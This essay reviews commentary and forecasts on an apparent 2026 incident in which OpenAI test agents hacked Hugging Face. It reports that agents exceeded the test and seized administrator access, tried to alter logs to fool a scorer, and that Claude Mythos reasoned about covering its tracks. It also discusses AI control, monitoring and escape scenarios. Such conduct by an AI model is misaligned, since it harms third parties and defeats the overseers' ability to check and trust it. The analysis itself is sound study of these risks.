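Scott Alexander said the attack had not surprised him. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written in July before METR had reported, he connected it to the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which somebody tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible and it turns the world into paperclips. Critics had come to think that language models made the story obsolete. They argued that a language model imitates human writing, so it will behave like a helpful assistant if its makers tell it to imitate one.

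Alexander and his co-authors had replied in *AI 2027* that this would last only until companies trained models to carry out long tasks. Because such training rewards success, they expected models to pursue success at the task at hand, repeat the kinds of action that had worked before, and seek abilities useful for tasks in general. Alexander considers the Hugging Face attack a "textbook-perfect" example of this behavior.

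He acknowledged that the test was about hacking, that OpenAI had removed some safeguards, and that the company may have built the test environment badly. He thought none of this weakened his argument, because the thought experiment describes an AI that does what it was told in a way nobody wanted.

Marcus drew comfort from the same behaviour. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, also from July, he noted that the system had followed instructions and hadn't set itself a high-level goal. He found an AI that cheats on a test less frightening than one that tries to take over the world. The two men agreed about what the agents had done, but Alexander thinks a goal supplied by people is dangerous enough.

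METR's August findings complicate Alexander's explanation. He believed the agents wanted the answer key, but they already had a way to produce the answers. Training that rewards each agent for its own score also wouldn't obviously lead agents to give up their runs for others. A supporter of the theory could reply that the agents were seeking abilities useful for tasks in general, but a theory that can explain both selfish and selfless behaviour after the event predicts less than it seems to.

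Alexander had better evidence that a model can break rules knowingly. When Claude Mythos came across an answer key in an Anthropic test, a tool that translates a model's internal processing into words produced text about how Mythos could cover its tracks. Yet in another test, Mythos posted details of its own exploit on public websites, which Alexander admits he can't explain.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was concerned with the attack's implications for other industries. In November, he told a conference in India that significant losses of control were already occurring in cyberspace and "could easily occur in financial markets", according to the Hindustan Times. He also said the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. In its narrower published account, OpenAI mentions administrator access to one research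 cluster.

Such a failure could count towards Manifold's loss-of-control question but probably not its billion-dollar one. Russell's example is hypothetical, but several US banks are reportedly limiting what their own AI agents can access.

### The view that little was new

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a Digital Spirits blog post from August, lists incidents that could have caused the same alarm months earlier. In April, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had escaped a test environment and then posted its exploit online, but the disclosure was deep inside a 244-page document. On 1 July, the security firm Sysdig described JadePuffer, apparently the first fully automated ransomware attacker.

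The worst case on the list is an attack on nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Whoever was behind it used Claude and ChatGPT for about three-quarters of the work and stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. The known harm was far greater than at Hugging Face, but the attack got much less attention, which shows that attention is a poor guide to damage. Because people directed the attack, it wasn't a mishap and is little evidence of whether agents disobey.

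The blog's explanation is that people notice an incident when somebody with authority tells them it matters. OpenAI and Anthropic publicised the summer's intrusions themselves, whereas little-known security firms reported the Mexican attack. By this account, whether an incident becomes a warning shot depends partly on how it is presented. According to the post, though, one thing was new in July: OpenAI's agents found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw.

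Several security specialists were unsurprised but still worried. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead tests of AI hacking ability at Meta, said in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the attack was alarming because the industry could have predicted it and hadn't taken basic precautions. He had earlier told Scientific American that it would look like an "inflection point" in hindsight. Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, recalled that when he began writing about AIs that hack on their own, in 2021, he considered the idea mostly science fiction. He now thinks such hacking will become more common without any major breakthrough.

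Anyone can say afterwards that an event didn't surprise them, and few of these people appear to have published a probability beforehand. Even those who really weren't surprised could still have been concerned. Someone who gave such an attack a 90% chance would have learned little when it happened, but would already have had good reason to worry.

### Monitoring and management

*The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security intelligence company Recorded Future, treats the incident mainly as a failure of management. The agents used techniques that human hackers already know, such as stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next, and most of their recorded actions failed. The company regards the agents' ability to chain these steps together as a real advance, but it was more concerned that OpenAI had removed safeguards without tightening its other controls.

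Marcus made the same criticism on American television on 31 August. In Brangham and Norris's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, he cited the agent that had called the attack arguably unauthorised in its reasoning. A monitoring program could have searched for such statements and alerted somebody, though OpenAI's staff hadn't stopped the test after the alarm in June.

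He also kept his low opinion of the agents, which he called "fundamentally not actually that smart". He argued that they don't really understand instructions such as not to steal passwords, and that the risk grows with the number of agents a company assigns to hacking. He had already considered agents unreliable and dangerous in 2025.

If careless management was the main cause, such incidents should become rare once companies isolate their agents and watch them properly. If the incidents continue in well-run tests, the models must be at least part of the cause. It is too early to tell, because incidents are usually disclosed after a delay.

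### Objections to the word "rogue"

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks the word "rogue" shifts the blame. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she calls it convenient for OpenAI to attribute autonomy or intent to its models, because this excuses the company and advertises how powerful its products are. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, reported that many observers saw OpenAI's phrase "unprecedented cyber incident" in much the same way. According to Sarah Rieger, managing editor of the Canadian technology site BetaKit, some people online took OpenAI's later phrase, "warning shot", as evidence of negligence and others took it as marketing.

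Other critics consider the language inaccurate. A column in The Korea Times, *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026), objects to the claim that the agents "wanted" an answer key, and compares the agents to a virus, which can do complex, coordinated damage without feeling anything. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* disputes Patel's description of the agents as "secret AI civilizations".

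Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, answered some of these arguments in July in *A big week for AI denialism*. He thought it absurd to call the attack a marketing stunt when the police were involved and OpenAI had failed to notice it for days. He agreed that talk of a model's intentions can distract from the people who built it. But he argued that a company can be responsible for its agents without fully controlling them, and that a firm whose data is being stolen won't care whether the agent taking it is sentient.

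Newton is right about the size of the damage. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental doomsday predictions reach a similar position from the sceptical side. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but they also think software can do terrible damage without it. The wording matters more for liability, because a court or parliament that believes nobody could have controlled the agents may be slower to blame the company.

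### Two academics revise their view

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are the best-known defenders of the idea that AI will resemble earlier technologies. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, described AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In May 2026, two months before the attack, they argued in their newsletter of the same name that restrictions need a stronger justification when a harm is only anticipated than when it has already occurred.

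They admitted to several mistakes that September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They had paid too little attention to what can go wrong while a company is still developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how unevenly AI abilities would develop, and so how quickly agents could become good at hacking.

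They have kept their main conclusion and still consider the incidents primarily a security problem. They believe that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They now add that companies need to invest in these methods to keep them effective against more capable agents, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. They would spend extra money on control (limits and monitoring around a model) before alignment (changing the model's own behaviour).

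The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, had already disputed this ranking. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to the original essay, it rejected the claim that control is sufficient without alignment. The July attack is weak evidence for either side because OpenAI's controls were too poor to show what good ones can do.

### A survey taken before the attack

The largest recent set of forecasts on this subject predates the attack. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and members of the public for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35%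 among the public.

The institute also asked when such an event would happen, if it did. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. For the median expert, this implies an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25) and 31% by 2035, although multiplying two medians gives only a rough estimate.

Those figures are far below the 75 to 80% that Metaculus forecasters gave to an AI malfunction by the end of 2031. The institute's threshold for deaths is half that of Metaculus, but its threshold for damage is about a hundred times higher. Metaculus forecasters may mainly have expected losses between $1 billion and $100 billion, or the two groups may have disagreed about the risk.

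A 62% chance over 24.5 years works out to a constant risk of about 4% a year, so if nothing qualifies in the second half of 2026, the expert's estimate should fall only to about 61%. The attack could have changed the experts' view of the future much more than the lack of a disaster did, but this survey can't show whether that happened. The institute planned to devote its next survey to the benefits of AI.

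The experts were much less worried about a global catastrophe. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2050. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%, according to the Hindustan Times. Some of the institute's forecasters expected smaller warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe became that large.

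### Luck or safety

Everyone in this debate accepts that the known harm has been limited, but they explain it differently. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the American security think tank CNAS, says "the world was lucky" and warns that the next incident may be harder to contain. Kapoor and Narayanan think the limited harm supports their "continuity hypothesis", because the agents' misbehaviour became widely known while they were still far from doing serious damage and bad at hiding their traces, which gave society time to respond.

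Cotra attributes the same poor concealment to a lack of effort. If she is right, agents could suddenly become much harder to catch once their task gives them a reason to hide from people. Under Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation, concealment should improve more gradually, with many visible failures along the way. The record gives some support to each. Platformer reports that most attempts to alter the logs failed, which suggests a lack of skill, but the agents were trying to fool a scorer, not a person.

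The number of incidents is also evidence. If each of the 59 on Manifold Security's list had a 10% chance of causing a billion-dollar loss, the chance of seeing no such loss would be 0.9^59, or about 0.2%, so the risk per incident was almost certainly lower. But the chance of seeing none would be 55% if the risk were 1%, and 94% if it were 0.1%. The record therefore can't reliably distinguish between these two risks, which imply a 45% and a 6% chance of at least one such loss in the next 59 incidents. It is even weaker evidence if most of the 59 were too small to have become disasters, or if later agents are more capable.

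Few of the participants have said what would change their minds. Kapoor and Narayanan come closest in *AI as Normal Technology*, where they say a test of their framework is whether the public reaction changes how companies behave. Alexander listed questions for people who have only recently begun to worry, such as whether an AI would resist shutdown in order to protect its test score. He also relayed Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and one that has left its servers and is evading human control. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, similarly separates breaking out and breaking in, which agents have done, from full escape and the infiltration of an AI company, which remained hypothetical in October. Readers can infer from these arguments which events should matter to each participant.

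| Possible event | Whose view it should affect | Known by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents run hidden copies inside an AI company | Would support Cotra; would count against gradual, visible failure | No confirmed case |
| Agents escape and keep running on outside servers | Would cross the line drawn by Hammond and Sourbut | No confirmed case |
| Agents choose a high-level goal of their own | Would remove one of Marcus's reassurances | No confirmed case |
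| Serious intrusions continue despite strong isolation and monitoring | Would weaken the view that management was the main cause | Too early to tell |
| Companies greatly improve their controls after small harms | Would support Kapoor and Narayanan | OpenAI has promised outside access; results unknown |
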